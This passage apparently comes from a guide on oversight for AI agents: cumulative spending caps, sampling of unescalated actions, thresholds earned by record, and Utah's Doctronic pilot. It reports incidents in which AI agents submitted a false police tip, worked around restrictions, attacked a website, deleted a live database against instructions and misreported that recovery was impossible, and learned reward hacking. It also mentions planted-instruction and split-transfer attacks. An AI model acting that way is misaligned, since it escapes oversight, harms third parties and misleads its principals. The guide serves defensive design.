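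OpenAI's study of code review also gives the objection some support. A reviewer could catch a large share of known serious problems with a small fraction of the computing power used to write the code. But as the reviewer got less computing power, its performance fell faster on code written by a model than on code written by people.

The main reply to the concern about shared blind spots is that a second model can have a different job and different information, even if it is closely related to the agent. Anthropic's 52 cases provide some evidence for this. A Claude agent had chosen the action in each case, and a classifier built on another Claude model blocked 83 percent of these actions. If the two had shared every blind spot, the classifier would have allowed nearly all of them. Invented cases are weaker evidence because they may include mistakes that the agent would never make.

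This reply doesn't cover errors that people also miss, since someone had to notice each of the 52 actions. It also doesn't cover people who try to deceive the reviewer, which Trębacz and colleagues found was sometimes possible. A deployer can reduce the overlap by using a reviewer from a different company, though the Apple Card case suggests this has limits. For actions where even one mistake would be unacceptable, it should use fixed rules that no model can override.

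### Combining the three at the retailer

The retailer can enforce the bans and limits in its payment and account systems, so that they hold whatever the agent decides. The agent may escalate an action that the rules allow, for example because a customer's story doesn't make sense, but it may not skip an escalation that the rules require. A second model can check the changes that no human will review.

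The agent handles 4,000 refunds, address changes and closures a day. Under the retailer's rules and the law, 140 of these go to staff before they take effect, which leaves 3,860 for the second model. If that model had auto mode's false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, it would wrongly stop about 15 a day. These cases would go to staff because the agent seldom has another way to pay a refund, whereas a programmer's agent can often find another way to finish its task.

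Suppose the 3,860 changes include ten a day that nobody authorized. At auto mode's miss rate, the second model would stop about eight of them. With the 15 false alarms, that makes 23 cases, within the 30 reviews the retailer has to spare. About two unauthorized changes a day would still get through, or between one and three given the uncertainty in Anthropic's figure. Both error rates come from programming work, so the retailer would have to test the model on its own refunds and address changes before relying on it.

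## Limiting small actions that add up

The retailer's refund limit, second model and staff reviews each apply to one action at a time, so none of them limits the total. If the agent can pay refunds of up to *t* dollars without approval, it can lose as much as *N* × *t* dollars over *N* refunds, and nothing limits *N*. A cumulative cap limits the total over a period, whatever the size of each action.

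### Three ways that small actions accumulate

An agent can repeat one mistake across many cases. A retry loop that costs a few cents an attempt can run up thousands of dollars before anyone notices. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogs 63 confirmed cases of AI agents overrunning their budgets. Khan looked for projects where this had happened, so the catalog shows that the problem recurs but not how common it is.

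Someone can also divide a large action into small ones, as Ratzlaf did with cash. Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated an attacker who split a $1.5 million transfer into orders below each purchasing agent's $50,000 limit, and every order went through. A budget shared by all the agents let through only $459,000, however finely the attacker divided the transfer.

Finally, several agents can each stay under their own limit but together exceed an acceptable total. In Mohammadi's main simulation, 50 purchasing agents all respond to the same warning of a price rise. The company accepts at most $250,000 in unrecoverable losses a day. No order broke its agent's limit, but losses exceeded $250,000 in all 300 runs and averaged 2.4 times that amount. The limits were enough with ten agents, but losses reached 48 times the accepted amount with 1,000. Mohammadi kept the $250,000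 fixed as the number of agents grew, so part of that increase comes from the setup.

The assumption that agents act alike has better support. In public test records that Mohammadi analyzed, a planted instruction led, on average, 84 percent of the agents that encountered it to take the same external action, even though they were working on different tasks.

### A day of wrong refunds

PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) reports that refund agents are already a commercial product. Suppose the invented retailer cuts its refund limit from $100 to $50 to be safe, then promises to refund customers whose parcels miss a guaranteed delivery date. The agent treats every estimated date as guaranteed. In one day, on top of the usual 3,000 refunds, it pays 1,500 refunds of $40 to customers who aren't owed anything. The retailer loses $60,000, and its staff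 see none of these extra refunds because each is under the limit. The second model might not help, because it could misread the promise in the same way.

The table compares five limits. It assumes that refunds arrive evenly around the clock, that only five an hour are normally for late delivery, and that payments pause when the total reaches a limit.

| Limit | When it stops the error | Wrong refunds already paid |
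|---|---|---|
| $50 for each refund | Never | $60,000 |
| Two refunds per customer a month | Never, if each customer gets only one | $60,000 |
| $150,000 a day for all refunds | After 20 hours | $50,000 |
| Alarm at 160 refunds an hour | After 51 minutes | About $2,100 |
| Alarm at 20 late-delivery refunds an hour | After 18 minutes | About $740 |

The limit on the daily total is slow to catch the error because legitimate refunds use up most of it. The alarm on late-delivery refunds is fastest because the error multiplies them more than tenfold but raises refunds overall by only half. To set that alarm, the retailer must be tracking the reason for each refund. The limit on the number of refunds per customer misses this error, but it would stop a customer from claiming $400 as ten smaller refunds. The retailer can use all of these limits at once, since software does the counting.

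An alarm has to pause payments as well as notify someone. If it only sends a message and a manager reads it four hours later, another $10,000 will have gone out. Mohammadi tested a circuit breaker that halted all purchases once observed losses reached the accepted amount. Final losses were 3 percent over that amount when the breaker received loss data instantly, but 2.2 times that amount when the data arrived late.

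The retailer should set an hourly alarm using data from individual hours, because hours vary more than daily averages do. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) report a large effect from a similar mismatch in *Recursive Governance*, where they simulated a monitor for changes in agents' reasoning. They aimed for false alarms on 5 percent of healthy agents in the highest-risk tier, but the monitor flagged about 90 percent when they set its threshold using larger samples than it would have in use.

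### What to count, over what period and for which agents

A cap should be based on the harm itself, or the closest thing to it that software can measure. For refunds, the retailer can count money. For account closures, it should count customers, because closing 500 accounts by mistake moves no money. For bulk edits, it should count the records changed.

Counting all the money that moves can make a cap needlessly strict. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) describes a budget that counts only unexplained losses, for agents that trade digital assets. An agent that swaps $10,000 of one asset for $9,990 of another uses $10 of its budget. Mohammadi's budget similarly charges 52 cents for each dollar of purchases, a cautious estimate of what the company couldn't recover. Halving this charge in the simulation led to losses above the accepted total in 32 percent of runs. Charging too much only blocked useful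 purchases, which people would notice, so a deployer that is unsure should estimate high.

The period a cap covers matters as much as the amount. A cap that resets at midnight lets an agent spend the full amount at 11 p.m. and again at 1 a.m. A rolling 24-hour total prevents that, but rolling periods can interfere with regular payments. Dakota, a payment platform, uses calendar periods because a rolling 30-day limit could block a monthly payment due on the 15th if the previous month had fewer than 30 days. A deployer can also combine a short period, to catch sudden bursts of spending, with a long one, to catch an error that stays just under the daily cap for weeks.

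All agents that can cause the same kind of harm should share one limit. If each has its own cap, the overall limit rises whenever the deployer adds an agent. The National Academies chapter describes the same problem with drinking water, where hundreds of chemicals that each pose a negligible risk could together pose a serious one. Proposed cut-offs for radiation were higher than those for food additives partly because there are far fewer sources of radiation.

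A shared total has to include payments in progress, or two copies of the agent could both spend the last $30. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, prevents this by checking the balance and reserving the money in a single step.

When an agent hands work to another, it should also hand over part of its own allowance. *Concordat* (2026), a programming tool for agents, works this way, although an early version let an agent increase its own allowance by handing over a negative amount. Wang (2026), in *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, proves that total harm stays bounded if every grant of authority uses up part of a fixed risk budget. In Wang's simplified model, if each agent with authority passes it on to more than one other on average, overall harm stays above a certain level however small the risk from each agent becomes.

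The software that makes payments should enforce the cap, and the deployer should test that it does. *Bounded Loops* (2026) reports that a spending limit in the researchers' own system looked correct to an operator, but nothing enforced it. The paper recommends asking which test would fail if someone deleted the enforcement code. The retailer could set a $100 cap in a test system, request three $40 refunds, and check that the software blocks the third.

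### Choosing the cap

A deployer can work backward from the largest loss it will accept before a person looks:

cap = *D* ÷ (*u* × *n*)

Here *D* is the largest acceptable loss, *u* is the share of the money that the deployer couldn't recover if every payment were wrong, and *n* is the number of periods that could pass before someone checks if the total never reaches the cap. If nobody ever checks, an error that keeps the total just under the cap can continue indefinitely.

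Suppose the retailer will accept a loss of $15,000, expects to recover nothing and has a manager check a sample every day. The cap is 15,000 ÷ (1 × 1), or $15,000 a day. If the manager checked only once a week, the cap would fall to about $2,140 a day.

Normal refunds total $120,000 a day, so a $15,000 cap on all of them would stop the agent after three hours. But suppose the warehouse has already scanned the returned item for all but $10,000 of those refunds. The retailer can then rely on the scans and apply the cap only to the rest.

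The wrong late-delivery refunds all count toward this cap. Together with the legitimate ones, they would reach $15,000 after about five hours, by which time the retailer would have lost about $12,900. The alarm on late-delivery refunds would go off much sooner, but the cap also covers errors that nobody thought to track. If normal business exceeded the calculated cap, the retailer would have to check more often, make more of the money recoverable or openly accept a larger loss.

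### How agent payment systems limit spending

Some payment systems limit only a single purchase. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* uses a payment token that works once, up to a maximum amount and before an expiry date. In Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment*, the allowance also names the merchant. These limits protect a shopper from an inflated charge, but they don't limit total spending if the agent can keep getting new tokens. Mastercard's *Agent Pay for Machines* gives the example of a coffee shop that sets one spending limit for an agent's whole plan to build a website, including photography, text and hosting.

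AP2, an open standard for purchases by agents, supports running totals. Under the *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a user who won't be present for a purchase first approves a mandate, a set of conditions that the purchase must meet. Ordinary software, not a language model, must check these conditions. The *Payment Mandate* specification lets the user limit the amount of each payment, how often the agent may pay, and the total. Each new payment plus all earlier ones under the mandate must not exceed the budget. Each mandate has its own running total, so two mandates with $1,000 budgets allow $2,000 between them. The current version doesn't cover an agent that passes its mandate to another agent.

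Dakota's rules show how easily someone can misread a cap. A shared monthly cap of $10,000 limits three payees to $10,000 between them, but a cap of $10,000 per payee lets them receive $30,000, and adding a fourth raises the total to $40,000. Dakota warns that a per-payee cap alone "bounds no total". When a user changes a limit, Dakota still counts past spending, so an agent that has spent $9,000 of a $10,000 limit has $11,000 left if the user raises the limit to $20,000. Previously, users had to cancel the mandate and create a new one, which gave the agent a fresh budget. Scheduled payments count toward the limit for the period in which they are due.

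A limit on total spending is harder to enforce when an agent buys from many stores. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* describes a shopper who lets an agent spend $300 a month on groceries. A fourth purchase could push the total over the limit even though the card is valid and the store has done nothing wrong. In September, EMVCo (2026), which maintains technical standards for card payments, released a draft framework, so far voluntary, that would let stores, banks and other participants consult a shared record of what the shopper authorized.

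### Do caps stop legitimate work on busy days?

A busy day can trigger a cap just as a widespread error can. If refunds without a returned item doubled to $20,000 after a holiday, the retailer's cap would stop them at 6 p.m. and leave about 125 customers waiting.

Mohammadi's simulation partly supports this objection. A budget equal to the accepted loss let through all ordinary purchases before the buying rush, but only 14 percent of those in the rush. Afterward, ordinary purchases stalled until the budget reset. Doubling the budget would let more through, but losses then exceeded the accepted amount in up to a third of runs. Allowing a limited number of extra purchases, with separate approval and a record of each, restored 93 percent of the activity after the rush but added $75,000 in approved risk.

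The retailer can check a few refunds before the cap stops payments. Narayanan and Nagaraj use a lower threshold for human review and a higher one for shutting an agent down. The retailer could warn staff at $12,000 and pause payments at $15,000. On the busy day, the warning would come at about 2:20 p.m., more than three hours before the pause. Staff could review ten recent refunds for $20. If the agent had misread the delivery promise, eight or nine of the ten would probably be wrong. If all ten were legitimate, staff could approve another $5,000 for the day.

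Separate caps also keep one misbehaving group of agents from stopping the others' work. In Mohammadi's simulation, giving each group its own share of the budget, while keeping the overall limit, let an unaffected group complete 89 percent of its work instead of 48 percent. Without such shares, an attacker who couldn't steal more money could still use up the budget and block everyone else.

### What a total leaves out

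A cap on the total money an agent pays out can miss harm to people outside the company. If the retailer's agent underpaid every refund by 4 cents, the total would fall, so the underpayments would not trigger the cap. The retailer would have to count customers' losses separately, however small each one is.

Some harms also can't be measured in a common unit. Mohammadi suggests separate budgets for harms such as exposed data and system downtime, since a dollar figure for either would be hard to defend. But separate budgets can miss patterns across them. An agent that reached 90 percent of its caps on refunds, address changes and closures in one morning would trigger none of them, though the combination might mean someone had taken control of the agent.

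Privacy losses are especially hard to add up because the harm depends on which facts are combined. If a retailer's agent tells a caller a customer's city, usual delivery day and nearest collection point, it could help a stalker find that person. Revealing one of those facts about each of three customers might do little harm, but a counter would record three disclosures in both cases. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes how an agent could extract a whole set of records through many small, individually authorized queries. It proposes tracking which records and fields an agent has accessed, and whether the data the agent reads is becoming more sensitive. The retailer could require approval before its agent reveals a second personal detail about the same customer to someone who hasn't passed an identity check. It could also bar combinations of details that would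 locate someone.

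## Checking unescalated actions and moving the threshold

A cumulative cap limits what an unnoticed error can cost, but it doesn't reveal the error. The retailer's staff see only the actions that the rules or the second model send them, so they learn nothing about the other 9,800 or so each day. To find out whether the threshold is set correctly, someone has to check a sample of those actions too.

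### What a clean sample proves

Suppose staff pick 300 unescalated actions at random and find no harm. If 1 percent of all such actions were harmful, the chance of finding 300 clean ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The retailer can therefore be 95 percent confident that the true rate is no higher than about 1 percent. With 9,800 unescalated actions a day, a 1 percent rate would still mean 98 harmful actions daily.

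For a clean sample of *n* actions, the highest plausible rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Actions checked, all clean | Highest plausible rate | Harmful actions a day at that rate | Cost at $2 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 98 | $600 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | $6,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | $60,000 |

If staff find one harmful action among the 300, the highest plausible rate rises to about 1.6 percent.

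These figures assume that the person checking recognizes every harmful action. If staff catch only 60 percent, a clean sample of 300 is consistent with a harmful-action rate of up to about 1.7 percent. At the 13.6 percent catch rate in Anthropic's experiment, the limit rises to 7.3 percent, or more than 700 harmful actions a day. Checking an action afterward can be more accurate than approving it beforehand, because no customer is waiting and the checker can see whether someone later complained or disputed a charge.

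The retailer can review 200 actions a day, and its queue leaves room for about seven more, or 49 a week. A weekly sample of 300 would need about 250 additional reviews, which would cost about $500. If a new error affected 1 percent of actions, a week's sample would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one case. Staff should check actions while they can still undo them, within 30 days for a closed account and two days for an address change.

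### Sampling near the line and in severe classes

A simple random sample consists mostly of record lookups, because they are the most common action. The retailer would learn more by checking extra refunds just under its $100 limit, which a small change to the limit would affect, and extra address changes and closures, where a mistake is more serious. The table compares the two ways to choose 300 actions, with invented results for the targeted sample.

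| Unescalated action | Number a day | Simple random sample | Targeted sample | Harmful ones in targeted sample | Estimated harmful a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record lookups | 6,000 | 183 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Refunds under $75 | 2,740 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Refunds of $75 to $100 | 200 | 6 | 80 | 2 | 5 |
| Address changes | 855 | 26 | 100 | 1 | 9 |
| Account closures | 65 | 2 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

Because the targeted sample favors risky actions, the retailer has to calculate the rate of harmful actions separately for each class, multiply it by the number of actions in that class that day, and add the results. This gives an estimate of about 14 harmful actions a day. Applying the sample's overall rate of 1 percent (three harmful actions) to all of the day's actions would give almost 100.

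The refunds just below the limit show whether the limit is too high. Two of the 80 checked, or 2.5 percent, were wrong. If the average refund is $88 and reviewers catch 60 percent of errors, reviewing one would prevent an average loss of about $1.32 and cost $1.50, so the limit looks about right. But two errors in 80 are also compatible with a true rate of 8 percent, at which a review would prevent a loss of more than $4, so the retailer should collect several more weeks of data before deciding.

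Targeting also leaves too few lookups in the sample to show much about them. Thirty clean lookups are still consistent with a harmful rate of almost 10 percent. Ordinary software can instead check whether every logged lookup has a matching identity check.

A model can also search all the records for less obvious problems. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search for evaluation runs in which Claude had reached the open internet. If ten of the 481 million transcripts had contained such an incident, a random 1 percent sample would have had a 90 percent chance of missing all ten. A full scan avoids this sampling risk, but it finds only what the scanning model recognizes, so people still need to check some of the transcripts it doesn't flag.

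### Incidents that a review could have prevented

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled out a form indicating that it might have information about one of the killings, as Anderson (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*. Anthropic notified the police 81 days later, on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police had marked the tip as spam but called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

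According to the published accounts, there was no threshold, because the model could send a form to a real police department without anyone's approval. Checking submitted forms within a day or two would have let Anthropic withdraw the tip almost immediately, though it would not have stopped the model from sending it.

Anthropic disclosed another case in the same October report, in which a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped first. The threshold existed in that case, but nothing enforced it. In most of the report's cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

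The runs that the transcript search looked for also involved an unenforced boundary. Anthropic's partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake left them connected. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defense, the configuration itself. For most evaluations, it had reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterward.

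In July 2025, a Replit coding agent also deleted a live database, although the software investor Jason Lemkin, who was using it to build an app, had repeatedly told it not to make changes. It then incorrectly reported that recovery was impossible, as Yan and colleagues recount. Lemkin had set the threshold in the right place by forbidding all changes, but he had set it only through an instruction, and the agent still had the access it needed to delete the data. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones.

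In early 2026, Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online school DataTalks.Club, asked Claude Code to remove some duplicate cloud resources. The agent used Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud systems from a stored list of what exists. The list also covered the live site, so one command destroyed a database with two and a half years of students' work, along with its automatic backups. Amazon restored the data about a day later from a copy Grigorev couldn't see. The threshold was misplaced because it treated deleting live systems as a routine change. Grigorev now reviews each Terraform plan and runs destructive commands personally.

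### Autonomy earned by record in Utah

A deployer can start by reviewing every action of a certain kind and relax the reviews as evidence accumulates. Utah is testing this with prescription renewals. An AI system from Doctronic interviews patients, checks for side effects and drug interactions, and recommends whether to renew a clinician's prescription. It can't prescribe controlled substances, change a dose or start a new drug.

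Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, set out three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every renewal after the system has issued it.
- After that, they review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

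The list of permitted drugs had about 190 entries, so 250 patients would have provided little more than one case per drug. The state has since changed the rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now moves to the second phase separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. This prevents a good record on allergy tablets from giving the system more freedom with heart drugs. The state also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

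In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. When a physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. At least one of the two accepted the renewal 97 percent of the time. This procedure could only raise the agreement rate, because the second physician didn't recheck renewals that the first had approved. Utah would also need second opinions on some approved renewals to find harmful ones that the first physician missed.

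Physicians also disagree among themselves. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical licensing board, reports that they agreed with the system as often as with one another. In an earlier status update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state said it had received no reports of serious safety incidents and that Doctronic had rated the disagreements as posing at most a minor-to-moderate risk. But outside testers found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to mislead the system, and a record built on honest patients provides little evidence about such cases.

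Another company in the program, Legion Health, has explicit pass marks for renewing psychiatric drugs. Physicians must agree with more than 98 percent of its first 250 decisions and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Neither of Doctronic's agreement rates would meet the first mark. A system that passes with four disagreements in 250 could still have a true disagreement rate of almost 4 percent.

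Seven months into the trial, physicians were still approving every Doctronic renewal in advance. That is slow for a company hoping to save physicians' time, but Utah doesn't let a company that misses a benchmark advance just because time has passed.

### How long a record has to be

The right number of cases depends on what a mistake would cost. With a catch rate of *r*, a clean record of *n* reviews leaves a highest plausible rate of 3 ÷ (*n* × *r*). The retailer can stop reviewing once that rate is below the break-even probability, *c* ÷ (*r* × *L*), for a review that costs *c* and a harm of size *L*. This means:

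*n* > 3 × *L* ÷ *c*

The catch rate cancels out because weaker reviewers make a clean record less convincing but also make each review less valuable. If a review costs $2, the retailer would need 60 clean cases before dropping review of a decision that risks a $40 refund, 750 for one that risks a $500 address fraud, and 7.5 million for a command that could destroy its $5 million database. It can therefore let the agent make small refunds without approval after a few days, but it should keep requiring approval for the database command however good the record looks.

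Utah's second phase is a useful intermediate step for reversible actions. The agent acts without waiting for approval, but staff check every case soon afterward, so the retailer can learn how the agent behaves and still correct its mistakes.

### Tightening after an incident

The retailer should decide in advance what result would make it tighten a threshold, because a team that has to choose after bad news may overreact or dismiss it. Suppose 0.2 percent of unescalated address changes are normally fraudulent and staff check 100 a week. Two or more fraudulent changes would turn up by chance in only about one week out of 57, so finding two is a reasonable trigger. For rare and disastrous actions, one case should be enough to tighten the threshold.

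The response depends on what went wrong. If the threshold was misplaced, as in Grigorev's case, the deployer should move it. Lemkin needed software that blocked the deletion, and a stricter instruction would not have helped. If staff saw the action and approved it, sending them more requests could make their reviews worse.

After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. Before restarting its own, it added a classifier that blocks attempts to escape the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked outside partners to state what is off limits as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than falsely claim that there is no connection. A false claim may lead a model to doubt that what it sees is real. Some high-risk training environments stayed closed until someone could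 review them by hand.

Utah has a stricter rule for pilots in which an AI system can start a treatment, such as a cream for acne, but the rule doesn't apply to the renewal pilots. The company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every case. For the retailer, a similar rule might cover only address changes, since sending every refund to staff after one stolen account would make the important requests hard to find.

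An audit should also include warnings that staff dismissed. Anthropic found that when its monitors gave valid warnings about flawed training environments, human reviewers sometimes rejected them as false alarms, which left the environments in use for longer.

### A model of when to take back control

Incidents can also justify closer supervision for a short time. Yan and colleagues model a project that switches between two modes. In one, a person directs the work with AI assistance and chooses how much effort to spend on checking. In the other, the agent works alone. Each error raises the rate of further errors for a while, and the effect then fades:

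current error rate = baseline rate + the remaining effect of each past error

Suppose an address change normally has a 0.3 percent chance of causing $500 in harm. Just after the agent misreads a customer's record, that chance rises by 1 percentage point, and the increase halves every ten actions. If a review costs $2 and catches 60 percent of harmful changes, it saves more than it costs, on average, when the chance of harm is above 0.67 percent. A person should therefore take over right after the misreading, when the chance is 1.3 percent, and hand control back after about 15 actions, when it has fallen to 0.67 percent.

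The full model penalizes each switch between modes to discourage repeated handoffs. Yan and colleagues trained software to choose when to switch and how much to check. In simulations, it scored better than using either mode throughout. Constant human control produced the best and steadiest work at the highest cost, while constant autonomy produced the worst and least steady work at the lowest cost. The trained software fell between them on all three measures.

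The evidence that errors cluster comes from 78 coding sessions with 52 errors and a separate test of agents in which 270 of 9,017 decisions were failures. But Yan and colleagues assumed, and did not test, that human checking interrupts a run of errors. They also assumed that the supervisor sees each error promptly, which was far from true in Philadelphia. They note that if detection is slow, errors can build up before anyone takes over, so steady supervision may be better than waiting for a warning.

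A retailer can use the idea without the mathematics. After a confirmed error, its software could send the agent's next 15 address changes to staff for review, then restore the normal rule if they find nothing wrong. If they find another error, the software should start the count again.

### When the model changes

A clean record is evidence about the version of the agent that produced it. An update can change how cautious the agent is, what mistakes it makes and how it responds to obstacles, even if its name and tools stay the same. If the old version had 30,000 clean actions and the new one has 300, the highest plausible rate of harm for the new version is 1 percent, unless the retailer has some other reason to think the two behave alike.

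Training can change behavior quickly. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model because the model had begun to find ways to earn rewards without doing the assigned tasks. In a later experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments that allowed such cheating. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, while the version from before the training didn't misbehave to the same degree. This was an extreme case, and an ordinary update might change very little, but a deployer usually can't tell from the version number how much a model's behavior has changed.

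Doctronic may face the same problem on a smaller scale. Physicians thought its system was overly cautious in 31 percent of the cases where it declined to renew a prescription, and the company told Fierce Healthcare that it could tune the system to approve more. That might help patients get their medicine, but the adjusted system would approve the kinds of cases that the current one sends to a physician. The existing record contains no unsupervised decisions on those cases, so they need new reviews.

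After each update, the retailer can run the old and new versions on 5,000 past requests in a test system where neither can move money. If they disagree on 80, staff can review those for $160 and see which version was right. This won't reveal mistakes that both versions make, and a model may behave differently in real use. The new version should therefore get full review for its first cases in each class, with a shorter trial where the old and new decisions matched closely. The retailer can keep the old version running until the trial ends.

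### Who may raise a threshold

Anyone responsible for the agent should be able to lower a threshold immediately, since the worst result is usually some delay. Raising one should require approval from someone who doesn't gain from the increase, a safeguard that McKesson's order limits lacked.

Utah separates these roles. A company can propose safety benchmarks, but the state's AI office and the agency that regulates the profession must approve them. The office's director must approve changes to Doctronic's safety protocol in writing, after consulting the licensing division. The state publishes the agreements and checks the main figures that companies report. It also tries to write the agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating fewer cases.

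Even so, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the trial's suspension in April 2026. The board had learned of the partnership only after the system went live. The state refused in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) because physicians were still reviewing every renewal, but it invited the board to examine the results. The state has since formed a working group with the board. Involving the board before the trial began would have been easier, when its objections could have shaped the first version of the rules.

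At the retailer, the customer-service manager could lower the refund limit but not raise it. An increase would need approval from someone in finance or risk who isn't judged on waiting times, and a change that exposes customers to losses would also need someone who handles their complaints. Whoever approves an increase should record:

- the old and new thresholds, and the actions they cover
- who asked for the change and why
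- the number of cases checked, the harmful ones found and the reviewers' measured catch rate
- the version of the model that produced those results
- the extra harm that the approver expects and accepts
- the date on which the increase ends unless someone renews it

Suppose the manager asks to raise the limit from $100 to $125. Staff review about ten refunds a day in that range, and past reviews show 2 percent are wrong. Dropping those reviews would save $15 a day in staff time but allow about $13.50 a day in losses that staff now prevent. The gain is only $1.50 a day, and it would disappear if a few fraudsters noticed the new limit, so the approver should probably refuse. If a holiday rush makes staff time scarcer, the approver could allow the increase for two weeks, after which the payment system would automatically restore the $100 limit.
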